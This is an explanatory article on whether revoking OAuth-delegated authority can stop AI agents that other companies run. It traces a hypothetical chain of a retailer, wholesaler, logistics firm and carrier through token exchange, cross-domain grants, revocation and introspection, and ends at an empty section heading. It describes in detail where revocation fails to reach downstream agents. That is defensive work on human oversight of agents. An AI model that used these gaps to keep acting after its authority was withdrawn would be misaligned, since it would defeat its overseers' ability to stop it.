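# Revoking delegated authority to stop AI agents run by other companies

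## What does it mean to stop another company's agent by withdrawing its authority?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task by acting on other software. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a loop. A person or another program sends the agent a request, and the agent's software passes it to the model with a description of the available tools. The model's output selects a tool, and the software calls that tool and feeds the result back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model or the surrounding program reaches a stopping condition. A tool may be a database, a payment service or another agent, including one that belongs to a different company.

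An agent that acts for someone needs permission. On the internet that permission is usually a token, a string of characters that the agent presents with each request to show another system what it may do. Revocation means declaring a token, or the permission behind it, invalid before it expires. Revocation ends an ordinary app's access to someone's data, and it might also be a way to stop an agent. When a person's task has spread to other firms' computers, the permission she gave at the start may be the only thing she controls there, and it is far from obvious that withdrawing it stops anything outside her own firm.

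Firms let their agents call other firms' agents for much the same reason they buy services from one another: a specialist already has the suppliers, the data or the contracts. In April 2025, Google published the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a common language for such calls. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reports that more than 150 organizations support it, though this count of backers is little evidence of how many working connections exist. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that companies in finance, healthcare and business computing already run agents that start other agents and act across organizational boundaries without continuous supervision.

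The A2A protocol assumes that the agent at the other end is opaque. The calling firm sees a card describing the other agent, an identifier for the task, and the states the task passes through, but not the agent's tools, memory, model or plan. An early version of Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* includes among its aims letting agents cooperate without access to each other's internal state. This lets competitors and suppliers work together without exposing their business, but it also leaves the calling firm with no direct control over the other firm's machine.

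### Alder, Birch and Cedar

In a hypothetical case, Nadia oversees the purchasing agent at Alder, a retailer. At 10:00 the agent orders 4,000 winter coats from a sourcing agent run by Birch, a wholesaler. Birch's agent finds the stock and delegates transport to a freight agent run by Cedar, a logistics firm. Cedar's agent books a truck through a carrier's booking interface. At 10:10 Nadia notices that the order should have been for 400 coats.

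Nadia is the overseer, the person who is meant to be able to stop the work. Birch's and Cedar's agents are downstream agents, meaning that other firms run them and they receive work or authority from an agent earlier in the chain. Nadia can shut down Alder's agent in a moment, but Birch's agent already has its own copy of the task and runs on Birch's computers, where she has no account. Birch has good reason not to give her one, since its sourcing agent serves other retailers too. Otsuka and colleagues also point out that a single agent configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous instances, so even an engineer at Birch would first have to find out which was handling Alder's coats.

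What does connect Nadia to all this activity is that it began with her permission.

### How OAuth represents permission

Kasselman and colleagues build on OAuth 2.0, an existing framework, in a draft written for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. An IETF working group has since adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version.

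OAuth was created partly to solve a revocation problem. Before it, people who wanted an outside application to use their account gave it their password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) notes that this gave the application far more access than it needed, and that the owner could cut off one application only by changing the password, which cut off all the others too. OAuth instead gives each application its own credential.

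Hardt defines four roles, and all of them exist within Alder before any other company is involved. Nadia is the user. Hardt's general term is "resource owner", an entity that can grant access. The purchasing records belong to Alder, which lets Nadia grant access to them. The purchasing agent is the client, the application that makes requests on her behalf. Alder's authorization server issues tokens and can revoke them. Alder's ordering system is the resource server, which accepts a token and carries out the request.

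The agent sends Nadia's browser to the authorization server, where she signs in and approves the actions the agent has requested. The server records a grant, the permission from which it will issue tokens, and returns a code to the agent. The agent proves its own identity, submits the code and receives an access token. The token has a scope, the list of actions it permits (here, reading stock levels and placing orders), and it expires after a limited time. The agent includes the token in every request to the ordering system. In a format many deployments use, the token names both the agent and the user for whom it acts, so Nadia's part in the order remains visible.

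Along with the access token, the authorization server may issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential used only to obtain new access tokens. The client never sends it to a resource server. When the ordering system rejects an expired access token, the agent sends the refresh token to the authorization server to request a new access token. Alder can therefore refuse at each renewal. Between renewals, the resource server may not need to contact the authorization server, because an access token can contain a signed description of what it allows, which the resource server can check alone. Hardt's standard doesn't cover communication between the two servers. Later extensions do, but under the basic framework the ordering system has no way to find out that Nadia has changed her mind.

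Inside one firm this is a small problem, since Alder runs both servers. Across firms, the same agent can have two roles. Birch's agent is a resource server when Alder's agent calls it and a client when it calls Cedar's. Each firm's services usually accept tokens only from that firm's own authorization server. The systems that rely on one authorization server form a trust domain, and the coat order passes through four of them: Alder's, Birch's, Cedar's and the carrier's. To move from one domain to the next, an agent exchanges evidence of its existing permission for a token that the next firm will accept, a step known as token exchange. Alder's agent therefore places the order with a token from Birch, and Cedar's agent books the truck with a token from the carrier. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, an industry standards body, South (2025) judged that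 OAuth worked well for agents within a single trust domain but had significant gaps beyond it. South called revocation "largely unsolved" for chains in which agents pass authority on to further agents.

### Four ways to stop the work

*Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft by Bucci and Lu for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, says that authorized people must be able to halt or override automated processes. But "halt" can mean four different things, and in the coat order different companies control them.

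| Way to stop | Alder's purchasing agent | Birch's sourcing agent | Cedar's freight agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the process | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
| Cancel the task | Alder | Birch, at the request of Alder's agent | Cedar, at the request of Birch's agent |
| Withdraw the authority | Alder (grant), Birch (token) | Birch (grant), Cedar (token) | Cedar (grant), the carrier (token) |
| Refuse the request | Birch | Cedar | The carrier |

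Ending the process kills the running program. This is the most thorough way to stop work on any one machine, but it is the least useful to Nadia because the only process she can end has already handed the work on. Ending it first could also make the task at Birch harder to cancel, because Alder's agent holds the task's identifier, and without that identifier nobody at Alder can easily ask Birch to cancel.

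Canceling means telling the program to drop one job while leaving it running. A2A provides for such a request, but Birch's software has to act on it, and Ghumare notes that trying to cancel a finished task produces an error. The request also goes only to Birch's agent. Alder's agent doesn't have the identifier of Cedar's task, so Nadia depends on Birch's agent, which has it, to pass the cancellation along.

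Withdrawing an agent's authority changes what it is allowed to do but not what it is able to do. Bucci and Lu insist on this difference between authority and capability, and argue that without explicit controls, a system will act up to the limit of what it can do. Withdrawal appeals to an overseer because it requires no access to Birch's computers and no cooperation from any language model. Kasselman and colleagues require that the model never have access to the agent's credentials. The surrounding software presents the token, and if the next system rejects it, the request fails whatever the model produces.

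That reasoning assumes that the token presented to the carrier depends on Nadia's permission, and it may not. An article on delegation between agents from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes a payer who asks a bookkeeping agent to make a payment, and the bookkeeping agent passes the request to a banking agent. In a clean design, only the banking agent needs authority at the bank; the others need only show that their request comes from someone entitled to make it. This is sound security practice because fewer agents hold powerful credentials. If the coat order worked the same way, however, Cedar's agent would book the truck on Cedar's own standing account with the carrier. OAuth allows this through a type of grant for clients that act on their own behalf. Nadia could then revoke everything she had granted, and the carrier would still have a valid token. The booking would stop only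 if Cedar had made its use of the account depend on Alder's order still being valid.

Revoking an agent's authority changes a record on an authorization server, but the truck booking is prevented only when the carrier's interface rejects the request. Bucci and Lu therefore place the critical control point at the moment of action, when the system should check the current state of the authority and deny the request if it cannot complete the check. An effect check, meaning a fresh check of authority when an action is about to take effect, is the strongest point at which to stop the booking. The carrier controls that check, but it is the party furthest from Nadia and quite possibly does not know she exists.

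### Four tests of a reliable stop

Whether withdrawing authority should count as a way to stop other companies' agents depends on what an overseer can expect from it. Nadia needs the stop to be complete, prompt, selective and verifiable.

A complete stop reaches every downstream agent, including any that Nadia has never heard of. She chose Birch but not Cedar, and Birch's agent may have asked two other freight agents for space. Bucci and Lu observe that someone who lets a delegate pass authority on loses direct control over how far it spreads, and that software can pass it on too quickly for people to follow. A partial stop can leave Alder worse off than no stop. If Birch's agent releases the coats and Cedar's agent keeps the truck, Alder may owe the carrier for an empty trip.

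Promptness concerns the residual window, the time after revocation during which some service still accepts a token that depends on the revoked authority. No mechanism can guarantee a window of zero. Bucci and Lu say that a race between a revocation and an action already under way is unavoidable, and they ask for rules that settle in advance whether such an action may finish. A reasonable standard is that the overseer knows the longest possible window beforehand, and that this window is shorter than the time the agents need to do something harmful. A five-minute window would be short enough if Cedar's agent waited for a clerk to confirm each booking, but too long if the agent could book the truck with one request at 10:11.

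The stop must also be selective, sparing work that others have authorized. One of Nadia's colleagues may have a correct order for boots in progress with the same sourcing agent, and Cedar's freight agent moves goods for firms that have nothing to do with Alder. How selective Nadia can be depends on how finely the credentials divide the work, and current practice here looks poor. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are fixed strings that identify an account but not the agent using it. Revoking a shared key cuts off every agent that uses it, a problem with shared passwords that OAuth was meant to solve. Selectivity also conflicts with completeness, because the easiest way to be sure of reaching every agent is to cut off far more than the coat order.

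Lastly, Nadia has to be able to tell that the stop worked. A confirmation from Alder's authorization server proves only that Alder's records have changed. A task state of "canceled" from Birch covers only Birch's work, and A2A gives her no view of Cedar's. If she hears nothing more, Cedar's agent may have stopped, or it may still be using a token that the carrier accepts. Kasselman and colleagues require durable logs that include revocations and their causes, and recommend that operators be able to reconstruct a whole chain of actions across service boundaries. But four companies would hold the logs of the coat order, and Alder can read the other three companies' logs only if they have agreed to share them. Even then, the logs might not reach Nadia until Wednesday, and she needed to know at 10:15 on Tuesday whether to phone the carrier.

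## How does authority pass from a person to another company's agent?

If Alder, Birch, Cedar and the carrier all follow the IETF's specifications, their software issues seven credentials between Nadia's approval and the truck booking. Nadia approves the first. The other six depend on rules that each company writes for its own authorization server.

### Nadia's consent

Nadia connects the purchasing agent at 9:55 on Tuesday, five minutes before it orders the coats. She signs in and gives her approval in her browser, a method that is called the authorization code grant in OAuth. Kasselman and colleagues recommend it whenever a person delegates to an agent. They also want the person to sign in by a method that resists phishing, such as a passkey, and the agent to prove its identity with short-lived credentials instead of a fixed secret.

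Many access tokens are JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), which are signed blocks of data made up of named fields called claims. Six of these claims matter for the coat order.

| Claim | Meaning | Value in Nadia's first token |
|---|---|---|
| sub | The subject, on whose behalf the agent acts | Nadia |
| client_id | The application that obtained the token | Alder's purchasing agent |
| aud | The audience, the service that should accept the token | Alder's ordering system |
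| scope | The actions the token permits | Read stock levels, place orders |
| exp | The time at which the token expires | 10:55 |
| act | The actor, a party using the subject's authority | Absent |

The scope covers an order for 400 coats or 4,000, so the token allows Nadia's mistake. Kasselman and colleagues call the task itself a "mission", and the agent usually receives it in ordinary language. They expect a planning step to work out which permissions a mission needs before the agent requests them, but their draft does not cover the method.

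### Exchanging one token for another

The first exchange may happen inside Alder. Suppose the ordering system has to check the coat order against a budget in Alder's finance ledger. It could forward the agent's token, but the ledger should reject it because the token's audience is the ordering system. Kasselman and colleagues call this forwarding an anti-pattern because it makes it easier for attackers to steal credentials and move to other systems.

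The alternative is token exchange, which Jones, Nadalin and colleagues defined in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an IETF standard published in January 2020. The ordering system sends Alder's authorization server a subject token, which represents the party on whose behalf it is asking. It can use the token it just received from the agent, because that token's subject is Nadia. The request can also identify the ledger as the target and ask for a narrower scope. The server validates the subject token, applies its own policy and returns a new token for the ledger. In the standard's first worked example, the new token lasts one minute.

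The request may include a second credential, the actor token, which identifies the party that will use the new token. Without an actor token, the result is impersonation. The new token identifies only Nadia, so the ledger cannot distinguish the ordering system's request from one she makes herself. With an actor token, the server can issue a composite token that identifies Nadia as the subject and the ordering system, in the act claim, as the actor. Jones and colleagues call this delegation, in which the ordering system keeps its own identity while representing Nadia. The server does not have to issue a composite token, even when it receives an actor token.

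The choice affects how selectively Alder can stop the agent later. If the ordering system impersonates Nadia, Alder cannot block it at the ledger without also blocking Nadia, and the agent's purchases will appear under her name in the ledger's log.

Each further exchange can add a layer to the act claim. The outermost layer identifies the current actor, and earlier actors are nested inside it from most recent to earliest. When Cedar's agent reaches the carrier, a full act claim would list Cedar's freight agent, then Birch's sourcing agent, then Alder's purchasing agent.

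A carrier that follows the standard can't refuse the booking on the ground that this history shows Alder's purchasing agent took part two steps earlier. Jones and colleagues say that a service must base its access decisions only on the token's top-level claims and the current actor, and that earlier actors are listed only for information. The carrier can still refuse Cedar's agent, and it can refuse Nadia if the token still identifies her as the subject.

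Another claim, may_act, names a party that may become the actor. Alder's server could name the ordering system in the may_act claim of the agent's token. When that token was later presented for exchange, the server could check the claim and refuse any requester other than the ordering system.

### Permission to delegate again

The may_act claim is the closest thing in the standard to a rule about who may receive Nadia's authority, but no server has to use it. The standard, by Jones and colleagues, has no claim that forbids further delegation or limits the number of steps. It covers only a request and a response, and sets no requirements for the trust between the parties.

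The operator of each authorization server decides which clients may exchange tokens, whether those clients must first prove who they are, what the new token permits, how long it lasts and whether it records the actor. Some of these choices are risky. For example, if a server skips the identity check, anyone who steals one token can exchange it for others.

In the coat order, Birch's server decides whether Birch's sourcing agent may engage Cedar using the authority it received from Alder. Alder's contract with Birch might forbid subcontracted freight, but the standard has no claim for expressing that. Listing Birch's agent under may_act would let that agent act for Nadia, but wouldn't settle whether Cedar's agent may do so too.

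A client may also ask for more than it needs. If it names several target services and several scopes in one request, it is asking for every scope at every service. For example, if Birch's agent asks to read and to book, and names both a warehouse system and a trucking system, it is asking for four permissions. It may have needed only to read at the warehouse and book at the trucking system. Jones and colleagues advise clients to limit what they request, partly because a server is more likely to refuse a broad request.

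A token exchange normally happens once and does not tightly link the new token to the old one, which stays valid. The server may consider the old token's expiry when it sets the new one's, but extending the old token later is not expected to extend the new one. Whether revoking the old token also revokes the new one depends on the deployment.

### On-behalf-of flows

Engineers often call an exchange like the one between the ordering system and the ledger an on-behalf-of flow. In Microsoft's identity platform, which has a flow of that name, a service that has received a user's token sends it to Microsoft's authorization server and gets back a token for the next service. The new token still identifies the user, who takes no part in the exchange.

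These flows begin after a person has approved something, and it may not be clear to that person what they approved. If Alder ran all its agents through one procurement app, the app would be the OAuth client, and the consent page and the client_id claim would identify the app. Nadia could not tell whether she was authorizing the purchasing agent or an agent that pays invoices.

*OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Thilina and Dissanayaka, 2025) proposes adding two parameters to the authorization code grant. In the first request, `requested_actor` identifies the agent that needs the user's authority, so the user's consent applies to that particular agent. When the app redeems the code, it includes an `actor_token` that authenticates the agent. The resulting access token records the delegation path from the user, through the app, to the agent. A resource server can also start the flow by challenging a request,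 so that the user is asked for consent when the agent tries to gain access.

The proposal helps only at the start of a chain of companies. Even a perfect consent page could not have shown Nadia the name of Cedar's agent, because Birch's agent had not yet chosen it at 9:55. The proposal has also stalled. Thilina and Dissanayaka published it as individuals, without a working group's backing. They last revised it on 25 August 2025 and let it expire in February 2026.

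### From one company to the next

Birch's services accept only Birch's tokens, so a token exchange at Alder's server doesn't by itself give Alder's agent access to them. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent can get access with two requests.

At 10:00, Alder's purchasing agent sends its access token to Alder's authorization server and asks for a credential addressed to Birch's authorization server. Alder's server returns a JWT authorization grant, which, despite its name, is a signed message and not the recorded permission from which Alder issues tokens. The agent presents this message to Birch's server, which verifies Alder's signature, identifies the person named as the subject, and issues a Birch access token. The agent uses that token to call Birch's sourcing agent. If Birch's server can't identify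 the subject, it must refuse to issue the token.

Birch's server can verify the signature only if it already trusts Alder's signing keys. Typically the two companies have exchanged keys, or Birch has configured its server to accept the ones that Alder publishes. Cedar must likewise trust Birch's keys, and the carrier must trust Cedar's. Alder needs no relationship with Cedar or the carrier. Long chains are practical because each company deals only with its neighbors, but Cedar and the carrier therefore have no technical basis for accepting instructions from Alder.

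Birch's sourcing agent repeats the procedure to call Cedar's agent. It gives Birch's authorization server the token it received from Alder's agent, asks for a JWT authorization grant addressed to Cedar's server, and exchanges that grant for a Cedar access token. Cedar's freight agent does the same before it contacts the carrier. Schwenkschuster and colleagues recommend addressing each grant to a single server, so that Birch's server cannot reuse Alder's grant at Cedar. This doesn't prevent further delegation, because Birch's server can sign a grant of its own.

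Schwenkschuster and colleagues also describe a variant in which the first company's authorization server makes both requests and gives its agent the final token. This variant suits a company whose agents cannot reach outside servers directly. In the coat order, Alder's server would also get a copy of the Birch token, which only the agent receives in the basic version.

Both authorization servers may add, remove or change claims at each crossing. Some changes are unavoidable, as when Nadia has one identifier at Alder and another at Birch. Others protect privacy. In an example from Schwenkschuster and colleagues, a financial institution removes a customer's account type from the message it signs for a payment company but keeps the transaction limit, which the payment company needs. Servers can also narrow the scope, and they need to check that a client isn't asking for more than its existing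 token allows.

That check is easy enough when the scopes are "read" and "write" at a single service, but much harder when "place orders" at Alder has to be translated into "arrange freight" at Cedar. Jones and colleagues leave the meaning of each scope to the service that uses it. Schwenkschuster and colleagues ask the two sides to agree on what the claims mean, but don't define a format for them. So someone at Birch or Cedar had to judge, when configuring a server, whether Nadia's permission to place orders covers booking a truck.

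Because claims can be changed, Nadia's name may also be missing from the tokens. Jones and colleagues mention that a token may represent only a pseudonymous user, to limit the personal data it contains. Birch's server could send Cedar a customer number instead of her name and leave out the act claim.

In their specification, Schwenkschuster and colleagues want services along the chain to be able to consider which other services handled a request before them, and one of their use cases depends on this. But under the token exchange standard, earlier actors in an act claim don't count in access decisions. An authorization server might consider those actors when deciding whether to issue a token and set the token's scope accordingly, but neither specification describes this.

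Schwenkschuster and colleagues strongly recommend, but do not require, that Birch's server not give Alder's agent a refresh token. One reason is that the agent could use it to keep obtaining Birch access tokens after Nadia had logged out at Alder or lost her access there. Without a refresh token, when the Birch access token expires, the agent can present the same JWT authorization grant again if it is still valid and Birch allows reuse. Otherwise the agent has to return to Alder's server for a new grant.

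The specification by Schwenkschuster and colleagues is close to becoming a standard. By mid-August 2026, their 19 July version was with the RFC Editor, who prepares approved documents for publication.

### When both companies accept the same sign-in

Many companies let their employees sign in to outside applications through one identity provider, a service that confirms who they are. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) extends this arrangement so that one application can call another, a pattern also known as Cross-App Access. The draft describes the two-request crossing in more detail.

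Nadia signs in to the purchasing agent's application through Alder's identity provider, and the application receives an ID token, a signed statement of who she is. The agent exchanges the ID token at the identity provider for a JWT authorization grant addressed to Birch's authorization server. Birch's server applies its own policy and may issue an access token, narrow the request or refuse it. Nadia doesn't have to approve anything at Birch.

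An ordinary OAuth connection between two applications isn't visible to the identity provider people use to sign in to them. Under this draft, the identity provider brokers the connection, so Alder can see which connections exist and allow or deny its agents' access to other companies in one place.

However, this method works only if Birch's server already accepts Alder's identity provider for sign-in, which is plausible if Alder's buyers use Birch's ordering website. The coat order could pass from Alder to Birch this way, but Cedar has no such arrangement with Alder, and Birch's agent doesn't hold Nadia's ID token. To pass the order on to Cedar, Birch's agent would need the general procedure or an identity of its own.

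The draft by Parecki and colleagues also allows a request to contain structured details in addition to a scope. Alder could use these to limit an order to 500 coats if Birch's server supported such a field. An agent may also send an actor token, but the draft does not define how the identity provider should check it or whether an act claim should result.

In the draft's example, the JWT authorization grant is valid for 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, and the access token obtained with it is valid for 24 hours. These are sample values, not recommendations, but they show that the second company's token can far outlast the grant used to obtain it. An IETF working group is developing the draft, which Parecki and colleagues last revised on 21 May 2026. That revision expires on 22 November unless they update it.

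### Transaction tokens inside one company

Birch's sourcing agent might consist of several programs. One searches the stock, another sets a price and a third reserves the coats. If they pass the original access token among themselves, it may end up in a log file or a crash report. Kasselman and colleagues point out that an attacker who found it there could start a new transaction with different parameters, such as a larger amount, because an access token usually permits more than one transaction requires.

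Birch can avoid this by exchanging the access token for a transaction token as soon as the request arrives. A transaction token is short-lived and contains a unique transaction identifier, identity information, and details of the caller and the transaction. Nobody can use it as an access token, for another transaction, or with altered details. In the coat order, it could fix the quantity at 4,000 for every program at Birch, which would preserve Nadia's mistake. The identifier would help her more, because Birch could use it to find every step of the coat order without affecting her colleague's boot order.

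When the order has to leave Birch, the agent can exchange the transaction token for an access token to another service. Kasselman and colleagues also refer to a separate draft, dated June 2026, that adapts transaction tokens for use between companies. The main specification for transaction tokens is also still a working-group draft, in its tenth version as of 6 July 2026.

### Recommendations for AI agents

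Kasselman and colleagues, who work at Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta, propose no new protocol. They wrote their draft partly because many groups were designing agent security separately and reinventing what already existed. The Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) working group, which normally deals with how programs identify themselves to one another, adopted the draft and by 9 September 2026 had replaced it with its own document, draft-ietf-wimse-aims.

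The draft treats an agent as one more program that needs an identity. Resource servers must consider both the agent's identity and the user's when deciding whether to allow a request. For resources behind another company's authorization server, the draft recommends the two-request crossing or a specification derived from it, such as the one by Parecki and colleagues. Like the token exchange standard, the draft has no rule about when an agent may delegate again or how long a delegation chain may become.

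It does provide for bringing the person back in. If an authorization server determines that an agent's request needs explicit confirmation, it should refuse the request or obtain further authorization from the user, for instance through a phone notification. Clicking "approve" in the agent's own interface isn't enough, because the authorization server makes the final decision. At Alder, such a rule might have shown Nadia the figure of 4,000 before the order went out. It is harder to apply at Birch or Cedar, where the server would need some way to reach her. Kasselman and colleagues concede that the notification protocol doesn't suit approvals in the middle of a task and may need more work.

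### Which company issued each token

Suppose each company follows the two-request crossing, issues its access tokens as JWTs and records every actor. Suppose also that Birch and Cedar pass on reference numbers instead of Nadia's name. By 10:08, the agents hold four access tokens.

| | Issued by Alder | Issued by Birch | Issued by Cedar | Issued by the carrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held by | Alder's purchasing agent | Alder's purchasing agent | Birch's sourcing agent | Cedar's freight agent |
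| sub | Nadia | Nadia's customer account at Birch | A reference number from Birch | A reference number from Cedar |
| client_id | Alder's purchasing agent | Alder's purchasing agent | Birch's sourcing agent | Cedar's freight agent |
| aud | Alder's ordering system | Birch's sourcing agent | Cedar's freight agent | The carrier's booking interface |
| scope | Read stock levels, place orders | Source goods | Arrange freight | Book a truck |
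| exp | 10:55 | 10:30 | 11:05 | 11:08 |
| act | Absent | Alder's purchasing agent | Birch's sourcing agent; nested: Alder's purchasing agent | Cedar's freight agent; nested: Birch's sourcing agent, then Alder's purchasing agent |

Three JWT authorization grants connect these tokens, for a total of seven credentials. Alder signed the grant addressed to Birch, Birch signed the one to Cedar, and Cedar signed the one to the carrier. Each server also chose its own expiry time, and the carrier's token outlasts Nadia's first token by 13 minutes.

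An authorization server can revoke the tokens it has issued and the permissions it has recorded. Alder's server can withdraw Nadia's recorded grant, revoke the first access token and any refresh token that came with it, and decline to sign further messages to Birch. But Birch's server issued the token Alder's agent used to place the order, Cedar's server issued the one Birch's agent uses to arrange the freight, and the carrier's server issued the one that can book the truck. All three are still valid when Nadia notices her mistake at 10:10, and Alder's server cannot revoke them because it did not issue them.

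## What happens when the overseer revokes a token?

At 10:11, a minute after noticing the mistake, Nadia opens the page where Alder's authorization server lists the applications she has approved and withdraws the purchasing agent's permission. What this stops inside Alder depends on how Alder's services check tokens. It won't stop anything at Birch, Cedar or the carrier unless someone has linked their tokens to hers.

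### The revocation request

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009; Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines the standard way to ask an authorization server to revoke a token. Its main purpose is to let an app have its tokens revoked when a person logs out or uninstalls it, so that no forgotten permission stays valid.

The request therefore comes from the client, not the person. The client sends the token and its own credentials to the server's revocation address, and may add a hint about whether the token is an access token or a refresh token. The server checks the credentials, checks that it issued the token to that client, then invalidates the token. Nadia can't send this request herself, because Alder's server issued the tokens to the purchasing agent. She can have the agent's software send it, or she can withdraw the grant, as she did at 10:11. The standard mentions that users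 may withdraw grants but leaves the method to each server.

Several tokens can depend on one grant. Every server that follows the standard must be able to revoke refresh tokens and should be able to revoke access tokens. If the agent's software submits the refresh token, Alder's server should also invalidate every access token under the same grant, provided that it can revoke access tokens. If the software submits an access token, the server may revoke the refresh token too. In IETF standards, a server can depart from a "should" for a good reason, and a "may" is optional.

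Each of these options can leave the agent running. If the software revokes only the access token and the server keeps the refresh token, the agent can obtain a new access token moments later. If the software revokes the refresh token on a server that can't revoke access tokens, the agent can't renew its access token but can use the current one until 10:55. Lodderstedt and colleagues tell operators to allow for the second case when they assess their risks.

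Bugs can also stop a revocation from spreading from one token to the next. A report in Red Hat's issue tracker describes such a bug in Keycloak, an open-source authorization server. When an application revokes an "offline" token, a refresh token for use while the user is away, Keycloak should treat the accompanying access token as revoked too, but it still reports that token as valid. This happens only if the user has also signed in to the same application in the ordinary way, a condition that a routine test could easily miss.

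The server returns status code 200 after a successful request. It also returns 200 if the token was already invalid, since the client has nothing left to revoke. A 200 is therefore weak confirmation when several companies are involved. If Alder's software sent the Birch token to Alder's server by mistake, Alder's server would not recognize it and could return 200, and the token would still work at Birch. A 503 is clearer because the client must assume that the token still exists, and it may retry later.

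"OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation" (Lodderstedt et al.) says that invalidation is immediate, but that in practice some servers may receive the update later than others. A large company may run many copies of its authorization server, and any copy without the update will still treat the token as valid. Operators should keep this delay short, though the standard sets no limit. It also forbids the client from using the token after receiving an HTTP 200 response. That rule works for an app that is logging out, but Nadia is trying to stop the client, so she can't rely on its compliance alone.

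*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) divides a revocation into six stages. The issuer records it, then queues a message about it. The recipient acknowledges the message, then stores it. The services that accept the token start refusing it, and finally no further action takes effect. A 200 response from Alder's server shows that Alder has reached the first of these stages.

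### Looking a token up or checking it locally

At 10:12, the purchasing agent sends Alder's ordering system another request. The result depends on which kind of access token Alder uses.

An opaque token is a string with no readable content, so the ordering system has to look it up on the authorization server. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015, RFC 7662) standardized this lookup, called introspection. The ordering system sends the token with its own credentials and gets back a short record. The only required field is `active`, which is true or false. Other fields can give the scope, user, client and expiry time.

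A value of true generally means that this server issued the token, the user hasn't revoked it, and it is within its period of validity. A server that can revoke tokens must check for revocation before it responds, so Nadia's revocation takes effect at the next lookup. The ordering system receives false at 10:12 and refuses the agent's request.

The server should not explain why a token is inactive, because the explanation could reveal too much about its records. As a result, neither the ordering system nor the agent can tell whether Nadia revoked the token or it expired. The agent's software will probably treat the refusal as an expiry and try its refresh token, which is another reason for Nadia to withdraw the whole grant.

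The alternative is a self-contained token, such as the JWTs in the coat order. The ordering system checks Alder's signature, the audience and the expiry time without contacting the authorization server. All three checks pass at 10:12, as they did at 10:05, because Nadia's revocation changed a record on the server but not the token. The ordering system will accept the token until 10:55 unless it has another way to detect the revocation.

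Lodderstedt and colleagues acknowledged this in 2013. They wrote that the two servers would need some further way to communicate to revoke a self-contained token immediately, and no standard for this existed at the time. Alder could have its authorization server signal the ordering system, or it could publish a revocation list. One IETF draft, Token Status List, describes a compressed list of token statuses that many services can share. A service that downloads such a list every ten minutes may be up to ten minutes behind.

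Companies accept these delays because each lookup adds a network request, and if the authorization server goes down, every service that depends on it has to either refuse all requests or stop checking. Richer allows services to cache (store and reuse) the result of a lookup for a while, which brings back some of the delay. Suppose the ordering system caches results for five minutes and looked up the agent's token at 10:09. It will reuse that result until 10:14, so it accepts the request at 10:12 even though Nadia has revoked the token. Richer forbids caching a result beyond the token's expiry time, and says that highly sensitive systems can turn caching off.

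A service can also combine the two methods, since introspection works on self-contained tokens too. Alder's ordering system could check the JWT locally when the agent reads stock levels, and use introspection only when the agent places an order. Most requests would stay fast, and revoking the token would still stop the agent from placing orders.

None of this makes Nadia's revocation effective at the carrier. When Cedar's agent presents its token, the carrier's booking interface can check it only with the carrier's authorization server, which issued it. That server has no record of a revocation, so it reports the token as active. The carrier would still accept the booking even if it turned off caching and looked up every token on every request.

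### Revocation after a token exchange

To stop the coat order at Birch, someone would have to respond to Nadia's revocation of Alder's token by revoking Birch's token too. The token exchange standard, RFC 8693, addresses this in three sentences that are easy to overstate.

Jones and colleagues write that an exchange "does not create a tight linkage between the input and output tokens". They then say that it may still be appropriate or desirable to pass on revocations, but that doing so is "not a general property of the STS protocol". (STS stands for security token service, the role an authorization server plays in an exchange.)

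The standard permits a server to revoke the second token along with the first, and suggests that this may be a good idea, but doesn't require it. It also defines no message for one company to send another when a revocation occurs. An overseer who knows only that every company in the chain follows the standard can't tell whether her revocation will spread.

In the two examples in the standard's appendix, the issued token expires about 50 and 59 minutes after the token that the client exchanged for it, which shows how independent the two tokens can be. Jones and colleagues also allow the server to issue a refresh token in an exchange, though they expect this to be unusual. They have in mind a client that needs access after the original credential has expired, such as one that works while the user is offline.

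That independence is useful. If Nadia asked the agent to watch coat prices overnight, she wouldn't want the work to fail because her own token had expired at 10:55. When her token expires, she may only have gone home, but when she revokes it, she has changed her mind. A design that lets downstream work continue after expiry will also let it continue after revocation unless someone provides a way to tell them apart.

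Revoking an exchanged token can fail even within one authorization server. According to another report in Red Hat's tracker, Keycloak 26.4.0 could not revoke access tokens that a client had obtained through Keycloak's standard token exchange, because it couldn't find a user session for the token. A company that tried to revoke a misused token of this kind would have received an error.

After Nadia revokes the token, Alder's server will not exchange it for a new message to Birch or any other supplier, because a server must validate a token before exchanging it. However, revocation doesn't recall the message Alder signed for Birch at 10:00. If that message is still valid and Birch's server allows reuse, Alder's agent can present it again at 10:12 and receive a new Birch token.

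Birch's agent can also keep delegating. The Birch token it received with the order is valid until 10:30. At 10:20, nine minutes after Nadia's revocation, the agent could present that token to Birch's authorization server and get a message for a second freight company. The server would check its own records and find nothing wrong.

Birch's server issued its token to Alder's purchasing agent, so under the 2013 standard Alder's software may ask Birch's server to revoke it. If Birch supports the request, Alder's agent can no longer use the token to call Birch's agent, and Birch's agent can no longer exchange it for further permissions. The token that Birch's agent already holds for Cedar remains valid, as does the one Cedar's agent holds for the carrier. Alder can't ask for either to be revoked, because the issuing servers gave them to those agents.

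Alder's software should send the A2A request to cancel the task, wait briefly for a response, and then revoke the tokens. Alder's agent needs a valid Birch token to send that request, and a valid Alder token to replace the Birch token. If Nadia revokes both tokens first, she may be unable to ask Birch to cancel.

### Revoking everything a person has authorized

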